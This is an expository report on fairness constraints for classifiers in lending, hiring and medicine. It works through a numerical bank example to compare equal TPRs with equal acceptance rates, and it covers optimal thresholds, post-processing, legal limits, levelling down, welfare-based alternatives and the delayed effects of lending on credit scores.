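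An applicant's claim to a loan rests mainly on the ability to repay. In the running example the recorded outcomes are correct, so the bank should focus on the true-positive-rate gap of 0.10. If the bank discovered that its staff had overlooked late payments by group A, it should compare acceptance rates within income bands until it had corrected the records. If unjust wages explained group B's lower base rate, the bank should keep reporting the acceptance-rate gap of 0.28 and consider offering loans that more of group B could afford.

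A job interview costs the employer little, and its purpose is to find out who is qualified. The employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. It therefore makes sense to compare the groups' invitation rates among candidates who meet the job's formal requirements, after checking that the job really needs those requirements. The employer should then compare the groups' job-offer rates, which would expose careless invitations.

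Patients' claim to a scarce medical treatment comes from their need for it. If some patients do not have the condition, the hospital should compare groups' treatment rates only among those who do. This is a true-positive rate with "qualified" defined as needing the treatment. It requires a direct measure of health, since past spending can understate a group's need.

If every patient needs the treatment, the hospital should include them all when it compares groups, but sharing the treatment equally may not be workable. In their 2024 paper, Hertweck and colleagues imagine ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only forty units exist. If each person got four units, all ten would die. The hospital therefore has to choose eight people, and a group criterion can require at most that members of each group have the same chance of being chosen.

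Giving two groups equal chances can also mean saving fewer lives. Suppose each group has 100 patients who will die without a treatment, and the hospital has only 100 doses. The treatment works for 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and doctors cannot tell in advance which patients it will save. Giving every dose to group A would save 60 people, while dividing the doses equally would save about 45. The acceptance-rate gap and the TPR gap are both 1 under the first policy and both about zero under the second, so the choice of measure makes no difference here. The hospital has to decide how many lives it would give up for group B to have an equal chance.

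## Moving thresholds to close a gap, and what it costs

After choosing which gap to close, a bank still has to decide whose applications to treat differently. If it is allowed to use group membership, it costs the bank least to keep ranking applicants by their chance of repaying and set a separate threshold for each group.

### The best thresholds under each constraint

Let c now stand for the threshold the bank would use without any fairness constraint, and let p(g) be group g's share of all applicants. If an applicant's true probability of repaying is s, accepting them is worth s − c to the bank, in suitable units. The bank then maximises the average value of its decisions minus λ times the gap, where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier.

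Accepting one more person from group A raises the group's acceptance rate, and it does so by more when the group is small. The price per person is therefore λ/p(A). In group B, where an acceptance narrows the gap, the bank receives λ/p(B) instead of paying. An acceptance is worthwhile when s − c − λ/p(A) is at least zero in group A, or s − c + λ/p(B) in group B. For statistical parity, the thresholds are

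group A: c + λ/p(A), and group B: c − λ/p(B).

For equal opportunity, an acceptance changes the gap only if the person is qualified, which happens with probability s. The price in group A is then λs/(p(A)π(A)), where π is the base rate. Setting s − c − λs/(p(A)π(A)) to zero and solving for s, and doing the same with the opposite sign for group B, gives

group A: c / (1 − λ/(p(A)π(A))), and group B: c / (1 + λ/(p(B)π(B))).

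Suppose c is 0.5, the groups are the same size, the base rates are 0.60 and 0.30 as before, and λ is 0.05. The thresholds for groups A and B are then 0.60 and 0.40 under parity, and 0.60 and 0.375 under equal opportunity. Parity gives every member of group B the same bonus, while equal opportunity gives a larger bonus to those who are more likely to repay, so equal opportunity never justifies lending to people with almost no chance of repaying.

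*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) notes that how far each threshold shifts depends on the group's size. If group B made up a tenth of the applicants, parity would move its threshold nine times as far as group A's, because changing the smaller group's rate affects fewer decisions. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) shows that with more than two groups, exact parity needs a separate multiplier for each group beyond the first. Its proof does not cover approximate parity for more than two groups, since nobody knows in advance which constraints will bind.

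### Finding the multiplier

The λ that closes the gap can't be found from the formulas alone, because it depends on how many people in each group have scores near the threshold. The running example therefore needs scores. The scores below are accurate, and if the bank accepts everyone who scores at least 0.5, they reproduce the earlier table exactly.

| Score | Group A | Qualified in A | Group B | Qualified in B |
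|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 480 | 432 | 140 | 126 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 48 | 140 | 84 |
| 0.40 | 220 | 88 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.20 | 140 | 28 | 220 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 4 | 440 | 22 |

As λ rises, the bank accepts fewer people from group A and more from group B, so the gap only ever shrinks and eventually changes sign. The bank can therefore search by bisection, trying a value in the middle of the possible range and then keeping the half that contains the answer. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, show how to limit the range. Under parity with two equal groups, λ need not exceed 0.25, where the thresholds reach 1 and 0. (Their own multiplier is twice the one used here.)

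The first trial value of λ is 0.125, which sets the thresholds at 0.75 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The bank accepts 480 people from group A and 340 from group B, so λ is too small. The next value is 0.1875, which moves the thresholds to 0.875 and 0.125. The bank then accepts 480 and 560, so λ is too large. The search settles on 0.15. At that value group B's threshold is exactly 0.20, and the bank accepts 140 of the 220 people with that score, perhaps chosen by lot. Real scores usually take many more values, so few people fall exactly on a threshold.

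Equal opportunity requires the λ of 0.05 used above. Group A's threshold is then 0.60, and the bank accepts 60 of the 80 people with that score. For the next table, we assume that a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 1.

| | No constraint | Equal TPRs | Equal acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (A, B) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.375 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| People accepted (A, B) | 560, 280 | 540, 340 | 480, 480 |
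| TPR (A, B) | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.87 |
| Defaults in group B | 70 | 106 | 218 |
| Profit | 540 | 524 | 428 |
| Share of unconstrained profit | 100% | 97% | 79% |

Closing the TPR gap costs the bank 3% of its profit, and closing the acceptance-rate gap costs 21%. Equalizing acceptance rates also reverses the TPR gap, from 0.10 to −0.15, with the bank accepting 72% of group A's qualified applicants and 87% of group B's. The two groups' error rates then add up to 0.47, above the minimum of 0.30 set by the difference in base rates.

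The multiplier also measures how much utility the bank loses by closing the last part of the gap. If a bank at exact parity allowed a gap of one percentage point, it could refuse 10 of the loans to people in group B with a score of 0.20. About eight of those ten would default, so the bank's utility would rise by 6. A bank with equal TPRs that allowed a one-point gap could accept 10 more people from group A with a score of 0.60, which would raise its utility by only 2. These gains have the same three-to-one ratio as the multipliers, 0.15 and 0.05.

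All this assumes that the scores are true probabilities. Sharma and colleagues use the same thresholds to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could reach at each gap size. They need only scores and group membership, and they fix the thresholds on one part of the data and measure errors on another. A bank can compare its own classifier with that limit to see whether a better method could make fewer errors at the same gap.

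### Adjusting a finished score

A bank that has bought its score can still set group-specific thresholds. Hardt and colleagues describe this as a step after training, or "post-processing". The bank needs past data on scores, groups and outcomes to choose the thresholds, but it doesn't need to see the features behind the score or change the model.

To equalise TPRs, the bank picks a target TPR, finds the threshold that produces it in each group, and works out the profit. In the example, targets of 0.72, 0.78 and 0.80 give profits of 521, 524 and 510. Hardt and colleagues show that the cost has a single low point as the target changes. The bank can find it by comparing two trial targets, discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeating.

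Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the groups must have the same FPR as well as the same TPR, and a single threshold for each group usually can't equalize both. The bank may have to use two thresholds for a group, accepting everyone above the higher one and a random share of those between the two. The group for which the score predicts worst limits the bank's performance, because the bank has to give up its more accurate predictions for the other groups.

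The same method works, though less well, when the bank has only a list of accepted and rejected applicants. Without scores, the bank can only reverse some decisions at random. In the example, the most profitable way to equalise TPRs is then to reject 70 of the 560 people it accepts from group A, which lowers that group's TPR to 0.70 and the profit to 490. With scores, the bank could find 60 more people in group B to accept, and the profit was 524.

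Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the best possible prediction from the available data, adjusting it gives the best possible classifier under equal opportunity or equalized odds. A nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal classifier. Post-processing may work less well in practice than this suggests, because the best possible prediction depends on which features are available. Hardt and colleagues recommend improving the features and collecting more data first, and adjusting the thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

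### The cost in American credit scores from 2003

Hardt and colleagues also calculated what each constraint would have cost a lender, using the 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They compared four racial groups (Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people) and assumed that lending was profitable at any score where at least 82% of people did not default. This assumption implies that a default cost the lender about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would not have defaulted.

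The most profitable policy set a separate threshold for each group at the score where 82% of its members did not default. The other policies kept the following shares of that profit.

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

The cost to the lender was less than a quarter as high under equal opportunity as under statistical parity. Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group.

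Black non-defaulters were at a disadvantage under a single threshold, but statistical parity made it easier for them to qualify than for other non-defaulters. This happened because, as with group B in the running example, matching the acceptance rates required accepting many people with low scores.

The ranking of the policies is more useful today than the percentages. The scores are more than two decades old, and the outcome was default on any account, not on a particular new loan. The profits are estimates based on historical scores, not lenders' actual earnings. They also rest on the assumption that borrowers' behaviour is fixed, although a lower threshold brings in people who might not have had a loan before.

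### Building the constraint into training

The bank can train its classifier to satisfy a constraint from the start, instead of adjusting a finished score. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, explain why this is manageable for both gaps in this report. They describe a classifier by f(x), the probability that it accepts an applicant of kind x. The acceptance rate and the TPR are both linear in f, meaning that each is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with fixed weights.

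The score table above has ten kinds of applicant, five in each group, so the bank has to choose ten probabilities. If f₁ to f₅ are the probabilities for group A, from the highest score to the lowest, then

acceptance rate in A = (480f₁ + 80f₂ + 220f₃ + 140f₄ + 80f₅)/1,000,

TPR in A = (432f₁ + 48f₂ + 88f₃ + 28f₄ + 4f₅)/600.

The bank's profit is linear in the same ten numbers, so maximising it under linear constraints is a linear program, which computers solve quickly and exactly. Celis and colleagues show that the solution is again a threshold with a correction, and that solving a second program gives the multipliers. This second program is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

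Predictive parity is harder to handle because the share of accepted people who are qualified is divided by the number of acceptances, which changes with f. Celis and colleagues fix a range for every group's rate, which makes the condition linear, and solve one program for each of many ranges. They use the same approach for ratio tests such as the 80% rule.

In practice a bank sets the parameters of a model rather than choosing f(x) freely for each kind of applicant. Most training methods limit a smoother substitute for the gap in decisions, such as the gap in average scores. Günlük and Lawless (2021), in *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, cite evidence that such substitutes do worse on fairness when the model is used on new data. They instead train short lists of "if" rules under the exact TPR constraint. The exact problem is too large to solve completely, so they add promising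 rules in batches for at most five minutes.

Training under a constraint can also make decisions about individuals erratic. Nachum and Jiang (2019), in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, found that as a lender gradually tightens the permitted gap, the decision on an applicant can change back and forth, rather than at most once as one would expect. They trained simple linear models on the Adult census data, the COMPAS data and a set of crime statistics, and in most cases even a group's average prediction rose and fell as the permitted gap shrank.

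Post-processing can have the same fault when the score ranks people badly. In one example constructed by Nachum and Jiang, 60% of the people in the lower half of a group's scores are qualified, none in the third quarter are, and all in the top quarter are. The best rule under exact parity rejects a member of that group who scores 0.24. If the lender permits a small gap, the best rule accepts this person, and if the lender permits a large gap, the best rule rejects them again. Nachum and Jiang prove that such reversals don't happen if the score is the best possible one for each group and the lender is willing to decide borderline cases at random, but they think few lenders meet these conditions.

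### Leaving group membership out of the decision

Some lenders can use group membership in their training data but not when deciding about a particular applicant. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that the best classifier still has a threshold, but one that varies with the applicant's other features. The lender trains one model to predict repayment and another to predict the group, and then combines them. Under statistical parity, an applicant with features x faces a threshold of

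c + λ·[P(A | x)/p(A) − P(B | x)/p(B)],

where P(A | x) is the probability that someone with those features belongs to group A. If the features reveal the group completely, this is the same as the pair of thresholds derived earlier. With equal groups, c = 0.5 and λ = 0.05, an applicant whose record suggests a 90% chance of being in group A faces a threshold of 0.58. One whose record suggests a 10% chance faces 0.42.

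Menon and Williamson also use the two models to explain how much a constraint reduces utility, which depends on how closely the probability of being qualified is aligned with the probability of belonging to a particular group. If the features that predict repayment don't predict the group, acceptance rates are already equal and the constraint doesn't reduce utility. In the running example, 480 of the 620 people with the highest score are in group A, so a bank can't move towards parity without rejecting many of its highest-scoring applicants or accepting many low-scoring ones.

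If the group is hidden from the final decision, a member of group B whose record resembles those of group A faces the higher threshold of 0.58, and a member of group A with a typical group B record faces 0.42. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) object to this in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* In their invented hiring data, experience determines who is suitable, and hair length matters only because it is correlated with sex. A classifier trained for equal hiring rates without access to sex at decision time favours people with long hair. It therefore rejects some short-haired women whom an ordinary classifier would have hired, and hires some long-haired men instead.

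They conclude that a decision-maker who wants equal rates gets a better balance between accuracy and parity by using group membership openly, and that this does not reorder people within each group by irrelevant features. The argument is persuasive as a comparison between two ways of reaching parity, but it does not show that parity is worth pursuing or that the open method is lawful.

### Halving the acceptance-rate gap in census data

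Rivas and Frank trained models of this kind on the Adult census data to predict incomes above $50,000. The models could use sex during training to control the gap, but not to make predictions. Rivas and Frank also used adversarial training for every model, which slightly alters the numbers in each record to cause errors and trains the model to avoid them. The comparison below covers logistic regressions with and without the parity constraint, tested on unaltered records.

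| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Men's acceptance rate | 24.9% | 16.5% |
| Women's acceptance rate | 6.4% | 7.3% |
| Acceptance-rate gap (men minus women) | 18.5 points | 9.1 points |
| Men's TPR | 57.5% | 41.8% |
| Women's TPR | 40.2% | 44.8% |
| TPR gap (men minus women) | 17.3 points | −3.0 points |

The constraint halved the acceptance-rate gap, and about nine tenths of the reduction came from accepting fewer men. The TPR gap closed and slightly reversed, mainly because the model missed many more of the men who earned over $50,000. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for qualified people and the accuracy for unqualified people, fell from 74.0% to 69.1%.

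These are averages over three runs. The standard deviation of the TPR gap was 4.3 points before the constraint and 4.4 after it, so the 20-point fall is clear but the sign of the final gap is not. When Rivas and Frank repeated the test on deliberately altered records, the constrained model's gap was negative in two runs and positive in the third. The gap reversed more clearly for a small neural network, from 8.7 points (standard deviation 4.9) to −8.7 (5.4). With the tightest constraint they tried, the logistic regression's acceptance-rate gap was about 1 point and its TPR gap was −17.9 points.

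The experiment compared two sexes, using one old dataset and one training method. An ordinary logistic regression, without adversarial training, had a TPR gap of only 12.2 points. Rivas and Frank did not add the parity constraint to that model, so the results can't show how much adversarial training contributed to the reversal.

How a gap closes also depends on the data. In the running example, parity means accepting 80 fewer people from group A and 200 more from group B, whereas the census model closed its gap mostly by rejecting men. A decision-maker should therefore check both groups' rates, not just the gap, before adopting a constraint that might work mainly by levelling down.

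### How well the methods work on other data

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested the post-processing method more widely. The study applied the threshold tool from Fairlearn, a free software package, in eight evaluations that included lending, criminal justice, health care and education. The gap fell in 9 of the 14 cases where acceptance rates originally differed by more than 20 points, but grew in 3 of the 4 cases where they differed by less than 5.

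The five failures among the large gaps had practical causes. Each became an improvement when Narla either left out very small groups or chose the thresholds on data that the model had not been trained on. A bank should routinely choose thresholds on such data, since a model's scores on its own training records are usually too confident. Four cases are too few to establish that adjusting a small gap is generally harmful, but they are a good reason to test new thresholds on fresh data before using them.

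Narla also found that identical runs of the tool gave different results, because it decides some borderline cases at random and the random seed for that step was not fixed. Fixing the seed made the audit repeatable, but those cases are still decided at random, which would not satisfy an applicant who wanted a better reason for a rejection.

A lender can also intervene earlier, by altering the training data before building a model. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares three ways of doing so on artificial records designed to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Reweighing, which makes some records count for more than others, gave the most stable and predictable improvement. All three methods reduced the differences between groups but also lowered predictive performance.

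*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* describes a model that learns from thousands of artificial tables to avoid encoding whichever attribute the user marks as sensitive. A bank could apply it to a new task without retraining it or knowing a new applicant's group. Across 120 tasks based on American census surveys, it reduced fairness gaps by 32% to 75% compared with the strongest existing model of its type, while accuracy fell by 2% to 11%. These ranges are wide, so a bank would have to measure the trade-off on its own applicants.

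### Whether group-specific thresholds are lawful

Setting a different threshold for each group costs a lender least, but it is often illegal. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, sex, age or national origin, among other things, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. If a bank requires a score of 0.60 from white applicants and 0.375 from Black applicants, two people with a score of 0.50 get different decisions because of their race. Lawyers call this "disparate treatment", and wanting to equalise TPRs is not a general defence.

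Employment law is even more explicit. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests, or adjusting the scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that used the thresholds derived above for men and women in a hiring test would break this rule.

Lenders used to have more freedom under special purpose credit programmes, which serve people who might not otherwise get credit on reasonable terms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau narrowed this exception in a final rule published on 22 April 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies.

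The same rule removed the "effects test" for disparate impact, which the consumer-law organisation NCLC traces to 1977. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute. KPMG (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged. A mortgage lender may therefore still have to justify a large acceptance-rate gap, even though it is forbidden to close the gap by setting thresholds by race.

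In the European Union, using a different threshold for each ethnic group would normally be direct discrimination under the Racial Equality Directive. But the directive allows member states to adopt specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. A bank would need to show that its thresholds fell within a measure adopted by a member state.

Training a model with group data but withholding the group at decision time avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment. It is still not clearly safe, because the model may favour or penalise people for features that matter only as signs of their group, as Lipton and colleagues describe. A court could reasonably ask why hair length, or a comparable feature in a credit file, affected the decision.

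Changing the single threshold for everyone is lawful but does not reliably narrow the gaps. If the bank in the running example lowered it from 0.50 to 0.40, it would accept 780 people from group A and 340 from group B. The acceptance-rate gap would grow from 0.28 to 0.44 and the TPR gap from 0.10 to 0.17, because many more members of group A than of group B have a score of 0.40. Collecting better information about group B's applicants, such as the rent records discussed earlier, is more promising because it can narrow the TPR gap without a second threshold.

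## Checking what happens to the people in each group

A bank can close both gaps and still leave its applicants worse off, because acceptance rates and TPRs do not measure what happens to people after they get a loan. To check, the bank has to decide what each result is worth to an applicant and compare each group's average utility before and after the change.

### When acceptance can harm

Suppose a repaid loan is worth +1 to the borrower, a default −1 and a rejection 0. With the present classifier, the average utility over everyone in the group is (480 − 80)/1,000 = 0.40 for group A and (210 − 70)/1,000 = 0.14 for group B. The classifier that closes both gaps gives loans to 240 qualified and 320 unqualified people in group B, so that group's average falls to −0.08, which is lower than the 0 it would get if the bank rejected all its members. Group A stays at 0.40, so the utility gap grows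 from 0.26 to 0.48.

No sensible bank would choose that classifier, but the most profitable ways of closing either gap alone, derived in the previous section, also do harm.

| Average utility | No constraint | Equal TPRs | Equal acceptance rates | Both gaps closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.384 | 0.400 |
| Group B | 0.140 | 0.128 | 0.044 | −0.080 |
| Gap | 0.260 | 0.268 | 0.340 | 0.480 |

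Closing either gap by moving thresholds makes both groups worse off. With these weights, a loan benefits an applicant on average only if their chance of repaying is above 0.5, which is also the bank's threshold. Without a fairness constraint, the bank therefore already makes every loan that is expected to benefit the applicant and no others.

This changes if a default hurts the borrower less. If the harm is only half as large as the benefit of a repaid loan, anyone with a chance of repaying above one third benefits on average, and equal TPRs make group B slightly better off. Nobody knows exactly how much a default harms a borrower, so the bank should repeat the calculation with several plausible values.

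### A drug that harms some patients

The same problem arises in Baumann and colleagues' example of a cancer drug, which benefits a patient on average only if the probability p of avoiding side effects is above one half. Members of a minority are more likely to have side effects because clinical trials did not represent the population well. The hospital treats everyone with p above one half, so it treats a smaller share of the minority. Equalising treatment rates might seem fair, because a risk of side effects does not make anyone less deserving of a cure.

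Treatment changes a patient's utility, in years of healthy life, from −0.4 to 0 if there are no side effects and from −0.4 to −0.8 if there are. (The paper gives the second change where it means the first, but the slip does not affect its conclusion.)

To equalise treatment rates, the hospital has to treat minority patients with p below 0.5, stop treating majority patients with p above 0.5, or both. If it treats 100 more minority patients with p = 0.4, about 40 of them gain 0.4 years each and 60 lose 0.4 years each, a net loss of 8 years. If it stops treating 100 majority patients with p = 0.6, they lose another 8 years in total.

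This result depends on the hospital's threshold also being the point at which patients break even. If the drug were so expensive that the hospital treated only patients with p above 0.7, minority patients with p between 0.5 and 0.7 would go untreated even though treatment would help them. In an experiment on predicting a numerical outcome, Heidari and colleagues also found that a fairness measure can severely harm the disadvantaged group's welfare when its moral assumptions do not hold.

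### Levelling down

A bank could equalize average utility by levelling down. In the running example, if a default is worth −1, no lending policy based on the scores can raise group B's average utility above 0.14. The bank could still lower group A's average to 0.14 by accepting only 175 of that group's highest-scoring applicants instead of 560 people. As a result, 385 people in group A would lose their loans and nobody in group B would benefit.

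Philosophers use such cases to argue against valuing equality for its own sake. The argument is old, but Temkin credits its name, the "Levelling Down Objection", to a 1991 lecture by Derek Parfit. Hertweck and colleagues add that it seems unreasonable to impose fairness that worsens everyone's prospects, especially if the groups themselves refuse it.

Levelling down can go unnoticed because a report that gives only the gap shows the same improvement whichever group's rate has moved. In Rivas and Frank's census experiment, the acceptance-rate gap narrowed mostly because the model accepted fewer men. In medicine, the stakes are higher. If a screening tool finds 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another, a hospital could equalise the rates by missing twice as many cancers in the first group. Anyone who wants to justify such a change should at least report how many people in each group it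 would help and harm.

Hu and Chen showed in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) that the problem can arise when a developer trains a classifier under a fairness constraint. According to *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019), which proposes equalising welfare instead, they studied a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, with a limit on the difference between two groups. They calculated how small changes to the limit affect people's utility and found that a stricter limit can make both groups worse off.

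Always preferring the classifier with the smaller gap therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms no one. In the table above, dropping the equal-TPR constraint would raise both groups' average utility and the bank's profit, but someone who judged classifiers only by the TPR gap would still recommend keeping the constraint.

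Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, notes that most egalitarians value people's welfare as well as equality. So one of their replies is that taking loans from 385 people is better in one respect but much worse overall. Gustafsson argues that the objection still matters because, on one way of measuring how bad inequality is, the objection leaves very little weight for equality.

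Other egalitarians object to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing, a position called deontic egalitarianism. They could blame a bank for neglecting its data on group B without seeing anything good in rejecting creditworthy people from group A. Telic egalitarians, by contrast, hold that inequality is bad in itself. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill argues that the most plausible forms of egalitarianism are neither purely deontic nor purely telic. O'Neill thinks we need to know in what ways an inequality is bad before we can say where equality should apply.

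Some egalitarians defend levelling down more directly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Savulescu and Cameron supported locking down only elderly people, partly because keeping everyone locked down would be levelling down. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) argues in response that levelling down is not simply wrong, since it can preserve something valuable.

A bank's decisions may also affect how people regard one another. In *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, Kong (2025) observes that most research on fair machine learning implicitly treats equality as an equal distribution of benefits, and looks for a broader account of equality. If a bank's refusals mark members of group B as second-class customers, ending that treatment could matter to people whose own loans do not change, in a way that average utility would not measure. But this is a weak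 reason to reject good applicants from group A when the bank could spend the same money on better data about group B.

### Alternatives to equality

Baumann and colleagues set out three alternatives to equal group utility:

- Maximin: choose the policy that gives the worst-off group the highest average utility.
- Prioritarianism: maximise k·U(worse-off group) + U(better-off group), where k is greater than 1.
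- Sufficientarianism: ensure that every group's average utility reaches a minimum t.

Suppose a default has a utility of −0.5 for the borrower. Without a constraint, the average utility is 0.440 in group A and 0.175 in group B. With equal TPRs, the averages are 0.432 and 0.181. If the bank instead kept its present threshold for group A and accepted the 60 people in group B who score 0.40, group B's average would still rise to 0.181, and group A's would stay at 0.440.

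This last policy is as good for group B as equal TPRs, and better for both group A and the bank, whose profit is 528 instead of 524. It leaves a TPR gap of 0.02, and closing that gap would take loans away from 20 people in group A without helping anyone in group B. A prioritarian would therefore leave it open. The two policies tie under maximin because group B's average is the same under both.

Maximin can also justify large losses for small gains. A policy that raised group B's average by 0.01 and lowered group A's by 0.10 would be an improvement under maximin as long as group B remained worse off. A prioritarian with k = 3 would reject it, because the weighted gain of 0.03 is smaller than the loss of 0.10.

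If the minimum is 0.15, the present classifier already satisfies sufficientarianism, however large the gap between the groups. If the minimum is 0.20, no threshold meets it, because the highest average group B can reach with these scores is 0.181. The bank would then need better information or a different kind of loan.

Critics of levelling down have proposed similar minimums for rates, so that a decision-maker must "level up". If every group's TPR had to be at least 0.75, for example, the bank would have to accept about 38 more people in group B, all with a score of 0.40, and could keep its decisions for group A unchanged. Accepting them would raise group B's average utility if a default is worth −0.5, but lower it if a default is worth −1.

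Baumann and colleagues also suggest requiring both that the groups have equal utilities and that the better-off group not fall below its unconstrained level. In the running example, the bank could not meet both requirements with its present data, because group B cannot reach a utility of 0.440.

Hertweck and colleagues point out that an auditor can check for equality or a minimum from the actual results, but can test for maximin only by comparing those results with what other feasible policies would produce. They also explain why someone who accepts maximin should still compare groups. If six people earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour, the lowest wage is 10 euros whether members of two groups alternate along the scale or one group holds the three worst-paid jobs. But only the second arrangement suggests that the lower-paid group faces unequal opportunities.

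### How lending changes later credit scores

A loan can also affect whether someone gets the next one, because repaying it raises their credit score and defaulting lowers it. Liu, Dean and colleagues studied this effect in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) with an "outcome curve", which plots the average change in a group's score against the share of the group that the bank accepts.

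The bank accepts people with the highest scores first, so each additional borrower is less likely to repay than the one before. The curve rises while new borrowers gain on average, peaks, and then falls. Liu and colleagues say a policy causes active harm if the group's average score falls, stagnation if it stays the same and improvement if it rises. They say a policy causes relative harm if it raises the average score by less than unconstrained profit-seeking would.

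The table below shows the curve for group B, assuming that a default lowers a score by half as much as repayment raises it. One unit is the score increase from repaying a loan.

| Group B's acceptance rate | Policy | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | No constraint | 0.175 |
| 0.34 | Equal TPRs, groups of equal size | 0.181 |
| 0.37 | Equal TPRs, group B a tenth of applicants | 0.175 |
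| 0.48 | Equal acceptance rates, groups of equal size | 0.153 |
| 0.56 | Equal acceptance rates, group B a tenth of applicants | 0.137 |
| about 0.88 | None of these constraints | 0 |
| 1.00 | Accept everyone | −0.050 |

A constraint helps group B only if it brings the group's acceptance rate to between 0.28 and 0.37. Above 0.37 it causes relative harm, and above 0.88 it causes active harm. Group size matters because closing a gap with the least loss of utility moves the smaller group's threshold further than the larger group's. If a default lowered a borrower's score as much as repayment raised it, equal acceptance rates would lower group B's average score by 0.004 when the group is small.

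In this model, unconstrained lending never causes active harm if every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. This assumption is plausible because a bank can lose the whole amount it lent but earns only interest.

Liu and colleagues prove that either fairness criterion can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Equal acceptance rates lower it if the group is small enough and lending to the group at the other group's unconstrained rate would lower it. Equal TPRs can also lead to too much lending. But suppose the two groups' score distributions differ only in that the disadvantaged group's is shifted down, and the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score. Then, under a further mild condition, there are group sizes for which equal acceptance rates lower the disadvantaged group's average score and equal TPRs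 raise it. With other distributions the reverse can happen.

Requiring equal TPRs can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 300 of group B's 1,000 applicants had a 90% chance of repaying and the other 700 had a 5% chance. The bank would accept the 300, far fewer than the 560 it accepts from group A. But group B's TPR would be 270/305, or 0.89, compared with 0.80 in group A. The most profitable way for the bank to equalise the TPRs would be to reject about 29 of the 300. Requiring equal acceptance rates could not have this effect, because it never reduces lending to the group that would have the lower acceptance rate without the constraint.

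Liu and colleagues tested the model on the 2003 credit scores, comparing Black and white people. They assumed that a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default removes 150, so a loan raises a person's expected score if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal acceptance rates lowered Black borrowers' average score. Requiring equal TPRs had nearly the same effect on that average as imposing no constraint. When a default cost ten times as much, the unconstrained bank lent so cautiously that neither criterion caused active harm.

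The criteria are also more likely to help if the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays. Without a constraint, such a bank lends too little to that group, so it can lend more before doing harm. But a bank that can predict how loans will affect people can help more directly, by deciding how much profit to give up and then maximising the disadvantaged group's average gain within that budget. In the running example, a budget of 12 would pay for accepting the 60 people in group B who score 0.40.

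This approach depends on the quality of its predictions. The main model assumes that a rejection has no effect on a person's score, and it tracks average scores through a single round of lending. A bank could check the assumptions by comparing the later scores of people just above and just below its threshold. These people were similar when they applied, so a later difference between their scores is a reasonable estimate of a loan's effect on the score of someone near the threshold.

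### When a fairer policy also helps the lender later

Valdrighi and colleagues used a similar model to ask when a lender would do better in later rounds by giving more weight to fairness now. The lender chooses a policy by setting a fairness weight between 0, where only its own losses count, and 1, where only fairness counts. Applicants' scores then change, and the lender applies the same policy to the new scores. A higher weight "dominates" a lower one if its later results are at least as good on both the lender's losses and fairness, and better on one of them.

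The result depends on people in the disadvantaged group at the lender's break-even point. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, which would rise to 60% if they repaid a loan and fall to 40% if they defaulted. If a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 1, the first loan makes no profit on average. If the person repays and returns, the next loan earns an average of 0.20. If they default and return, the lender can reject them at no cost. Accepting this person therefore adds 0.10 to the lender's expected profit in the next round, compared with rejecting them.

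Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if accepting such people leaves them less costly to the lender than rejecting them does, some higher weight dominates every weight below a certain level. This result is for what they call Rawlsian fairness, which means reducing the burden on the worse-off group, and under which a higher weight never lowers either group's acceptance rate.

Egalitarian fairness means reducing the difference in burden between groups. It needs two more conditions because the lender may also reject more people from the advantaged group. The lender's gain from the disadvantaged group must outweigh its loss from the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged group.

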